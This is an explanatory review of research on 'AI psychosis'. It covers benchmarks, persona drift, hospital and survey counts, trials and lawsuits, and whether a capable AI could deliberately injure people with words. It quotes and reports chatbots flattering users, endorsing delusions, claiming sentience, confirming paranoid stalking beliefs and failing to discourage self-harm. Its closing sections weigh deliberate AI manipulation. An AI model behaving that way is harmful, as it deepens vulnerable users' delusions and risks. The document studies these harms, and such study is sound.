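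Trying to make a real user delusional would be unethical, so researchers mostly test chatbots on simulated users. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to imitate people who often posted on Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. Each simulated user exchanged 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. A program scored the messages for delusion-related language, and the scores rose as the conversations went on. The scores stayed level or fell for simulated users based on people who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. Adjusting the chatbot's replies to the current score greatly reduced the rise.

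The score probably measures subject matter as well as delusion. The researchers trained the program to distinguish posts on those forums from posts elsewhere, and some of the forums are about feeling detached from reality or daydreaming too much. Someone can write about either without believing anything false.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations instead of simulating users. The researchers took 589 extracts from the chat logs of 18 people, gave each model the text up to one of the user's messages, and had GPT-5.1 judge the model's reply. In the original logs, 86.2% of the chatbot replies they examined showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, but the researchers had chosen those extracts because they were bad. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when they ran it again, which is a fairer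 baseline for comparing other models.

GPT-5.4 did much better, at 15.6%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 11.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, at 64.1%, and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Larger and newer models were not consistently safer. A low delusion score did not always mean a model was safe. One small Qwen model scored about 13% but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

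DelusionEval also supports the idea that long conversations are riskier. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its chatbot only on short exchanges would miss this increase.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to study how the replies changed over time. The messages portray a stressed, lonely man who is sleeping badly. He starts with a sensible question about online privacy, comes to suspect that somebody is targeting him, and later suspects that his friends, his family and the AI itself are involved. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the exchange as an ordinary conversation or as a possible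 mental health problem. The table shows four patterns that the researchers considered potentially harmful.

| Pattern | Models | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Saw a clinical problem on day 3 and advised the man to step away from the chatbot on 28 of 30 days |
| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Saw a problem on days 7 and 14, but never advised him to step away |
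| Late or unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1; Claude Haiku 3.5; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Saw a problem only between days 21 and 26 |
| Joining in the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; DeepSeek-V3; Claude Sonnet 4 | Never saw a problem in 30 days |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit none of these patterns and arguably did best. They identified a problem on days 5 and 6, did so consistently from about day 10, and advised the man to step away on more than 20 days.

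Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for suggesting that the man talk to somebody else before it had helped him question his fears. By day 3, he had only mentioned lying awake thinking that someone was watching him through his devices. They have a point, since he might move to a more agreeable chatbot. Still, referring him to somebody else too early seems a much smaller mistake than encouraging him for a month.

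The man in the study was simulated and sent the same message on day 20 whatever a model had told him on day 19. The study can therefore show which models detected that he was getting worse, but not whether any of them would have made a real person worse. Each model also had only one conversation with him, and companies have since released newer models.

### Persona drift

One possible reason long conversations go wrong is persona drift, in which a model slips out of the helpful assistant character its developers trained it to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three openly available models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a prophet and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the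 ordinary assistant to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much it is behaving like its usual self.

The models stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with coding or writing. They drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if with a therapist, or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Both subjects come up repeatedly in the logs of people who became deluded.

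The researchers limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. Let *h* be the model's activations at one layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length one) and *τ* the lowest position they will allow. The model's position on the axis is ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, and the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

The formula changes nothing when the model is above the limit, because the minimum is then zero, and adds back exactly the shortfall when the model has fallen below it. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on a set of prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, without lowering its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other abilities.

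They also tested the cap on a conversation in which a pretend user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B was conscious and that the two of them were developing a new theory of AI sentience. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, the model without the cap replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." When they replayed the same user messages with the cap on, the model was more cautious about consciousness and did not reinforce the delusion.

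The user's words were the same both times, so the cap very likely caused the difference. But this was one staged conversation with a model much less capable than the leading chatbots. The cap also changes several things at once, including how readily the model agrees and what it claims about itself, so the experiment doesn't show which of them had been strengthening the delusion.

Findings on persona drift also seem to conflict with the strong influence that Mehta and colleagues attribute to the chatbot's own earlier messages. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. However, the staged conversations lasted at most 15 turns, while some of the real ones ran to hundreds of messages, so the chatbot's consistency with itself may take longer to build up.

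### Experiments on people

Tests of models can't show how agreement affects a person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people about conflicts with others, including real ones from their own lives. Some participants received responses from a sycophantic AI that took their side, and others from one that did not.

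In one analysis, the sycophantic AI raised people's ratings of how much they were in the right by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. Yet they trusted this AI more, thought its answers were better, and were about half a point more willing to use it again. Their sense of being in the right rose more if they already had a favourable attitude towards AI.

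The loop requires both effects, because a user has to become more certain and then come back. But the participants were ordinary people with ordinary quarrels, and being half a point more interested in using a chatbot again is much weaker than dependence. Unless the user returns every night, the effects may also fade, as most effects of persuasion did in the experiments on political opinions.

### Agreement, human likeness and the search for meaning

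Researchers disagree about which part of this process matters most. If the chatbot's agreement matters most, developers should concentrate on making chatbots less sycophantic. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues and the experiments on quarrels both support this view. Someone who already has a firm delusion is harder to help, because contradicting a delusion directly often fails, even when a therapist does it. Making chatbots less agreeable might therefore do more to prevent delusions than to treat them.

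Another view is that chatbots are dangerous because they seem human. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions, and some felt that it understood them. A modern chatbot can also declare its love and remember the user's birthday. Moore and colleagues think that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic attachment or misrepresent their own sentience, partly because all 19 users in their study had treated the chatbot as a person. But many people have chatbot companions and never become deluded, and some of the 19 may have started treating the chatbot as a person because they were already becoming ill. An experiment could at least test whether human likeness makes people more certain of their beliefs, by giving healthy volunteers chatbots that agree equally often but differ in whether they claim to have feelings.

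A third view starts with the user. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, describe psychosis as a change in a person's whole relation to himself and the world, which a chatbot's constant, emotionally attuned replies may then shape. According to a related theory, aberrant salience, ordinary things begin to feel unusually important, and a delusion is the person's attempt to explain why. If this is right, the number 417 already felt important to Daniel before he opened the chatbot, and a book on numerology might have helped him explain that feeling nearly as well.

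The history of psychosis gives this view some support. In 1919, a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. *AI in Psychotherapy* mentions later delusions about radios that listen, satellites that spy and implanted chips, and notes that just hearing of a technology can inspire a delusion. Television inspired delusions about special messages from presenters, and the internet inspired beliefs that apps were reading people's thoughts. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* says that beliefs about apps can draw on how closely recommendations match a person's interests. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) therefore see chatbots as the latest material for an old illness, though they accept that sycophancy may make it worse.

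A viewer who thinks a television newsreader is speaking to him has to find every hidden message himself, because the newsreader will not confirm any of them or suggest a new one. Other people on an internet forum can do both, but they also sleep, lose interest and argue. The psychiatrists who proposed the amplification spiral, quoted by Dupré (2026) in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, think this is why AI "may actively co-construct" a delusion, whereas older technologies only supplied its subject.

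If chatbots have merely replaced radios as a subject of delusions, we would expect roughly as many people to fall ill as before. If chatbots' replies strengthen delusions, we would expect some people to fall ill who would otherwise have stayed well, or some to take longer to recover.

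## How often chatbots harm people, and how far they are the cause

Chat logs from people who already feel harmed can't show how common the harm is. To find out, researchers have to count cases in a group of known size, then estimate how many of those people would have become ill without a chatbot. They have started counting, but the estimate is much harder to make.

### Cases in hospital records

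Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence psychosis in a large medical setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 of these patients as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. That is about one patient in 7,700.

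Reviewers read the records that a keyword search had found to mention AI. This left 73 patients with both a diagnosis of psychosis and some mention of AI, according to a Chinese news report, *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (刘, 2026). Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis of 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it, much as earlier patients had delusions about radios. Chatbot use seemed to make no difference to the remaining 17.

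The researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played in the 28 cases of AI psychosis.

| Part played by the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it worsened symptoms the patient already had | 18 |
| Object: the delusion was about the AI itself | 6 |
| Catalyst: new symptoms began during use | 3 |
| Co-author: user and chatbot kept building a harmful fantasy together | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

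Only three patients had new symptoms that seemed to start with the chatbot. But the start of psychosis is often hard to date, because many people spend months sleeping badly, withdrawing from friends and feeling vaguely suspicious before anyone calls it an illness. A reviewer who reads about those months in a doctor's notes may call the chatbot an amplifier when the early changes would not have led to psychosis without it. The count of zero for co-authorship is also less informative than it looks, because a doctor might write only that a patient "has been talking to ChatGPT about his mission", and a reviewer can't tell from that who came up with the mission.

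Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but hadn't used it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and a chatbot will always give them one. The difference could also have other explanations. People in a first episode tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more. Doctors also ask new patients more about their recent lives than they ask patients they have treated for years.

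Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study, about 16 would have appeared in that period. However, the number of people using chatbots rose several-fold over the same years, and by 2025 doctors had read about AI psychosis in the news and knew to ask about it. A better test would be whether new cases fall once people move to less sycophantic models.

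The records must miss some cases. A patient may be embarrassed to mention the chatbot, or the doctor may write only that the patient "spends all night online". Many people who develop delusions never see a psychiatrist, and some residents of Tennessee see one at another hospital. A study in Denmark had the same problem. PsyPost reports that researchers there searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including by worsening delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, told Neuroscience News that this was only "the tip of the iceberg", but added that the study did not show that chatbots had caused the harm.

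Counts based on patient records can also include people whom chatbots didn't harm. The Vanderbilt researchers used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated, and a note that a patient got worse while using a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause.

The figure of one in 7,700 comes from 215,712 patients already receiving mental health care, so it does not measure the risk to an ordinary user. These patients were more likely than most people to develop psychosis, but many had conditions such as anxiety and no sign of psychosis, and some never used a chatbot. If half of them used one, the rate among users was about one in 3,900. The risk that a chatbot will make things worse could be far higher for a patient whose psychosis is just beginning and who talks with one every night, but estimating it would require knowing how many such patients there were, including those who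 came to no harm.

### A survey of friends and colleagues

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who had offered an explanation for Jessica Taylor's psychosis, surveyed his readers to find cases that hospital records miss. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he reports asking 4,156 readers whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He did not reveal the subject when he invited them, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part.

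About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people in their life, for a total of 623,400 people, or one case for every 8,100. He rounded this to one in 10,000 per year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

Respondents may not be able to keep track of 150 people. Alexander checked this by asking how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers were close to the true rates. But someone can know a friend's name without being told that he spends his nights decoding messages from a chatbot, so the survey can only detect cases serious enough for others to notice.

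Alexander could classify 66 of the readers' descriptions and judged that six did not involve psychosis at all. Of the other 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had a major risk factor such as drug use, and 16 had picked up strange ideas but otherwise lived normally. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor. Counting only people like these six, he put the rate at one in 100,000 per year. Even that may be too high, because some of them may have had a history that the friend describing them didn't mention.

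Some of these six might also have become psychotic anyway. NIMH estimates that there are 15 to 100 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, so between about 90 and 620 of the 623,400 people would develop it in a year for ordinary reasons. Many of them would be using chatbots, because so many people do, and some would talk to the chatbot about their new beliefs. We would therefore expect a handful of friends to fall ill while using ChatGPT even if it were harmless.

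### What the companies count

The companies that run chatbots can see far more than a hospital or a blogger can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

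ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

These numbers could be far off, because something so rare is very hard to measure. Suppose that in every million users, 100 are psychotic or manic, and a program catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 of the others, that adds 600 people. The program would then report 690 per million, or 0.07%, when the true figure is 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces some false positives because a stricter one would miss too many people in danger. The system will also miss anyone who hides their symptoms or doesn't talk about them.

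Anthropic, which develops Claude, has studied both what the chatbot does in such conversations and the state of the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", among other things. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating.

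Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. They think the true figure is higher, since people who act on bad advice don't always come back to report it. They also found signs in about one conversation in 300 that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

Claude more often distorted reality by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users believed that a network of relatives, colleagues or spies was stalking them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Most of the patterns found in the study got worse as the conversation went on, which fits a feedback loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion than to the average conversation.

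These figures are shares of conversations, so they can't be converted directly into a number of harmed people. If someone had ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, and each carried an independent risk of 0.076%, the chance of at least one severe conversation that year would be about a third. If the severe conversations instead came from a small group of people who have them every night, nearly everyone else would have none. The study's data can't be used to distinguish these cases, because each conversation was analyzed separately to protect users' privacy. Distorted beliefs are also a much broader category than delusions, and include a user's belief that an ex-boyfriend is a narcissist when a chatbot has wrongly assured them of it.

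### How many would have become ill anyway

More than a billion people now use AI. If OpenAI's figure of 0.07% held for a billion users, 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. But the WHO estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is only one of the illnesses that involve psychosis. If those billion users were typical of humanity, more than three million of them would have schizophrenia even if chatbots didn't exist.

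The figure of 700,000 is therefore not evidence that chatbots make people psychotic. Nor is it evidence that they are safe, because most people with schizophrenia don't have obvious symptoms every week or describe them to a chatbot, and those who are very ill may not use one.

OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning is just as ambiguous. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had talked about it to a chatbot in five or six different weeks, 0.15% of adults would have done so in an average week, the same as OpenAI's figure. Nobody knows the real number of weeks, so the figure is compatible with chatbots having increased suicidal planning, reduced it or had no effect.

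Alexander's estimates are easier to compare with the ordinary rate because they are also for new cases per year. His strict rate of one in 100,000 would mean 10,000 new cases a year among a billion users. Those users would ordinarily have between 150,000 and a million new cases of psychosis a year, so even if chatbots caused all 10,000, they would raise the rate by only 1% to 7%.

If chatbots increased first episodes of psychosis by 5%, a hospital would find the rise almost impossible to notice. A hospital that usually sees 500 cases a year would see 25 more, and the number varies by about that much from year to year by chance. A country of six million with 3,000 cases a year could detect an extra 150, but a change in cannabis use might produce the same increase. Chatbots could therefore be making tens of thousands of people ill worldwide without this showing clearly in the statistics. Or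 they may mostly affect people who would have fallen ill that year anyway.

The most useful evidence would show whether psychosis or chatbot use came first in individual patients. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by psychiatrists in San Francisco and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories. If a patient's messages became strange only after weeks of ordinary conversation, and the chatbot was the first to suggest the central idea, the log would be better evidence of the chatbot's role than a note written in the emergency room. The study would still need logs from similar people who stayed well.

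### Loneliness and dependence in randomised trials

Loneliness and dependence are common enough to study in trials. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the best-known trial, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or to talk with one of two ChatGPT voices, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or ones on any topic they chose.

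On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also spent less time with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change. The differences between the groups were mostly small. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed better than text at first, but this advantage shrank among people who used them a lot.

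The most widely noticed finding was that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This part of the trial wasn't randomised, since people decided how long to talk. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might have nobody to talk to in the evenings, spend two hours a night with ChatGPT and end the month lonelier than he began. The breakup would explain both the loneliness and the chatting. But he might also turn down a colleague's invitation because he would rather talk to ChatGPT, in which case the chatting would also be making him lonelier. Knowing how lonely he was on the first day wouldn't separate the effect of the breakup from the effect of the chatting, because the breakup happened later.

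Researchers can find out how far chatbots cause harm by randomising how much people use them. Allcott and colleagues (2020) did this for Facebook. They paid about a third of their volunteers, chosen at random, to give it up for four weeks, and found that doing so made them slightly happier. We would learn more from the same experiment with heavy chatbot users than from another survey.

Other trials have found benefits, at least in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues) found that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with another person, and that people who talked with one daily for a week kept feeling better afterwards. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot designed with clinicians' help, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks,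 depressive symptoms had fallen by about half on average among the depressed people who used it, a much bigger improvement than among those on a waiting list. Users spent about six hours each talking with it. But being on a waiting list is discouraging in itself, and staff watched the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for users of ordinary chatbots.

Some trials have found little or no effect on users' wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships said they later followed its advice, yet after two or three weeks they felt no better than people who had talked about their hobbies. Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged a relationship with the user, in trials with about 3,500 people. Over a month people became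 attached to it, but their psychological and social health did not measurably improve.

My reading of these trials would be different if they had followed the people we are most worried about, but none of them did.

Participants in the trial of 981 people mostly used a chatbot for minutes a day over a few weeks, whereas people who become deluded have often talked with one for hours a day over months. A trial of that size would also probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

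Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average of under 15 minutes a day is reassuring about most teenagers, but 2% would still be 20,000 in every million. OpenAI also found that nearly half of teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes of being reminded to take a break, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Some of them would have stopped anyway, and the report doesn't compare them with teenagers who saw no reminder.

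People who are already unwell can benefit too. Neuroscience News reports that the Danish researchers found patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found 30 who said it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. We can't check what would have happened to those 30 without the app, but the same is true of most people who say a chatbot harmed them. If chatbots help some users and hurt others, the effects could cancel out, leaving an average near zero.

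### Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

Statistics help least in court, where the decision is about an individual. In an American civil case, the family generally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm, though it needn't have been the only cause. If chatbots raised the rate of psychosis among their users by 5%, only five in every 105 cases would be due to them, so a family relying on that figure alone would lose. The family needs evidence about the particular person, which chat logs often provide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, by contrast, nobody had recorded the crucial phone call.

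The first major case concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, alleging that the app was a defective product that had made him emotionally dependent. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what the characters say. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let most of the claims go ahead. She did not decide whether the app had caused his death, and no jury will, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with his mother and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms.

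The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in spring 2025 sued OpenAI that August (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It argued in its reply to the court that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

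If the logs confirm both sides' accounts, a jury would have to weigh 100 good replies against a smaller number of bad ones. The chatbot could have caused the death despite the good replies, because a person in crisis may act on the one reply that agrees with them. But the user's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived without the chatbot.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three by people who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or a breakdown. The plaintiffs allege that the company rushed out GPT-4o despite warnings that it was too sycophantic. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son, who then killed himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. This case also raises the question of whether a company has a legal duty to someone who never used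 its product.

When Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or breakdown. A company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement isn't an admission that the claims are true.

Outside court, OpenAI's main defence is that every society includes people in distress, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably reach some of them. The base rates support this. The company also says its models have improved. In its tests on difficult conversations about mental health, 92% of replies from an updated GPT-5 met its standards, compared with 27% from the previous version. These tests measure replies, not what happens to users, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

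OpenAI has also admitted that its systems have not always "behave[d] as intended in sensitive situations", and that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This may matter in court, because most of the lawsuits are about long conversations.

Whether the newer safeguards work is also in dispute. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's mode for teenagers, using more than a dozen accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. 凤凰网 reports that alerts to parents came late or not at all, and that the chatbot did not consistently suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. OpenAI answered that the alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still did not trigger an alert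 promptly.

State governments also sued OpenAI that month. States often bring such cases under consumer-protection laws, which prohibit companies from misleading customers or treating them unfairly. Under these laws, a state may be able to win without proving that a chatbot made any particular person ill.

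## Whether a highly capable AI could injure people with words on purpose

The chatbots in those lawsuits probably did not aim to hurt anyone. If they contributed to the harm, they did so mostly by agreeing with people who needed someone to disagree with them. A more capable AI might do more harm if it chose its words to injure the listener, whether a person had told it to or it had arrived at that goal some other way.

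People who argue about this are often defending different claims. One is that a few well-chosen words could cause a breakdown in anyone. Another is that a long conversation could seriously harm many ordinary people. The most modest is that sustained contact, over weeks or months, could harm some vulnerable people. These claims are easy to confuse because "AI could drive people mad" could describe any of them.

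None of these claims is about superpersuasion as such, since an AI could talk nearly everyone into switching banks without making anybody ill.

### The argument for deliberate harm

The case that a highly capable AI could injure people on purpose has four premises:

1. Language can cause psychological harm.
2. Skill at causing it can improve with intelligence.
3. An AI could get the access, time and trust it needs.
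4. The people it talked to would not leave, or get help, in time.

Language can cause harm, but in the clearest examples the words carried terrible news, such as a doctor's scan results, or came from someone the listener depended on, such as a father. A chatbot may be able to cause harm without being either, because false warnings about wind turbines gave volunteers real symptoms, and some people already depend on chatbots for company.

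Whether intelligence helps is less clear. In the experiments on political persuasion, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only slightly more persuasive. Manipulative people don't seem to be especially clever either. Michels (2022) combined 143 studies and found almost no link between intelligence and traits such as callousness and manipulativeness. The CIA's MKUltra programme spent years looking for ways to control minds, without much success, although *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests the research was not very careful.

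An AI could practise persuasion far more than any person or spy agency. By the essay's calculation, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour, with people reporting their opinions after each one. Causing harm would be harder to practise. People can report a changed opinion as soon as a chat ends, but it may take months to find out whether it has made them ill, and by then many other things will have happened to them. A developer would also have to injure a great many people to collect the data.

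Sceptics doubt that an AI could get enough influence over people's lives to harm them, because much human influence depends on exchanging things it can't give, such as a hug or a promotion. A user who dislikes a chatbot's replies can also stop using it more easily than a son can avoid his mother. But most human persuaders have little time for each person. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do because they spend so much time together, and an AI could give that much attention to millions of people at once.

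The claim that people wouldn't leave or get help in time seems the weakest, at least for most people. People walk away from unpleasant conversations, and their friends notice when they are unwell. About nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's workshops did not join. But people have less reason to leave a conversation they enjoy, and participants in the experiments on quarrels trusted the sycophantic AI more than the other one. Isolated people may also have no friends to notice that they are unwell.

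All four premises have to be true of the same person at the same time. A woman who trusts a chatbot completely but eats dinner with her family every night is in less danger than her trust alone would suggest.

### Whether a few words could break anyone

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the economist Bryan Caplan said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". "Words don't work that way," he added. His interviewer, who worries about AI much more than Caplan does, agreed.

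Caplan gave no evidence for this, but there is some. Few short messages are worse than a cancer diagnosis, which comes from a trusted doctor and is usually true. In the Swedish records, suicide became more common in the week after diagnosis, but fewer than 0.01% of patients died that way.

Caplan's denial covers only ten words. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a psychologically normal person who follows a very biased news source for a long time will find it hard not to absorb its views. A reader can therefore share his confidence about ten words and still worry about much longer exposure.

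Someone who believes in dangerous sentences could answer that doctors don't choose their words to do damage, and that people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences. Most are gibberish, but perhaps one would have an effect that no human has thought of.

Computer scientists have found that they can make artificial neural networks fail with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered for that purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice. A network that correctly labels a photograph of an elephant may label it a clock with high confidence after small changes to the pixels. If the brain has similar weaknesses, some string of words might have an equally bizarre effect on a person.

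*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, another forum post, argues that any mind that evolved naturally ought to contain "zero days", because evolution builds minds haphazardly. A zero day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's makers know about it. The post proposes finding such flaws in minds by recording the behaviour of thousands or millions of people and looking for patterns, as social media companies can.

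But evolution also gives us a reason to expect people to resist manipulation. Our ancestors lived among people who would have gained by manipulating them, so anyone who fell for easy tricks would have been at a disadvantage. *Risks from AI persuasion* concludes that we should expect untrusted strangers to have no easy ways to manipulate us. This argument applies less well to tricks that only a machine could find than to those other humans could have discovered.

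Finding such sentences would be very hard even for a machine. People who make adversarial examples often have the network on their computer. They can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and try thousands of versions, each on the network in exactly the same state. Nobody can do this with a person. Each attempt changes the listener, who may also become suspicious and leave. And a sentence that worked on one brain might do nothing to another, much as an attack on a Windows computer usually fails on one running Linux, even if both show the same page.

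### Altered images and human judgement

Human vision also seems much more robust than machine vision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that after more than a decade of work, the small changes that fool networks still do not fool people. The paper's explanation is that the set of images a network would confidently call a cat has far more dimensions than the human equivalent, so there are many more independent ways to change an image without changing the network's answer. The set is so large that almost any picture, even one of an elephant, is close to an image the network would call a cat. If this is right, people have far fewer weak spots of this kind, at least in vision.

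Altered images can still sway human judgement a little. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither picture showed one. More often than by chance, people chose the picture that the researchers had altered to look more cat-like to a neural network.

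*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as which images they showed and which answers they offered. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour. The two findings are compatible, because a slight bias in a forced choice between two pictures is a much weaker effect than interpreting an image the way the network classifies it.

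Neither study was designed to upset anyone or change an important belief. Even if an altered photograph convinced someone that an elephant was a clock, she would be mistaken about the photograph but not injured.

### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

The closest experiment with language did find sentences that had a predictable effect on the brain. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They trained a program to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to a sentence, using the numbers the language model GPT-2 XL computes when it processes it. They then ran the program on about 1.8 million other sentences and picked 250 with very high predicted responses and 250 with very low ones.

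The predictions were correct in three new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, the first group of sentences raised the response by 85.7% and the second lowered it by 97.5%. The researchers repeated the test on four other people, showing sentences of the same kind together. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%.

Tuckute and colleagues describe this as controlling brain activity, but the sentences were innocuous. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among those with a high predicted response, and "We were sitting on the couch" was among those with a low one. The response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, probably because odd sentences take the language areas more work to process.

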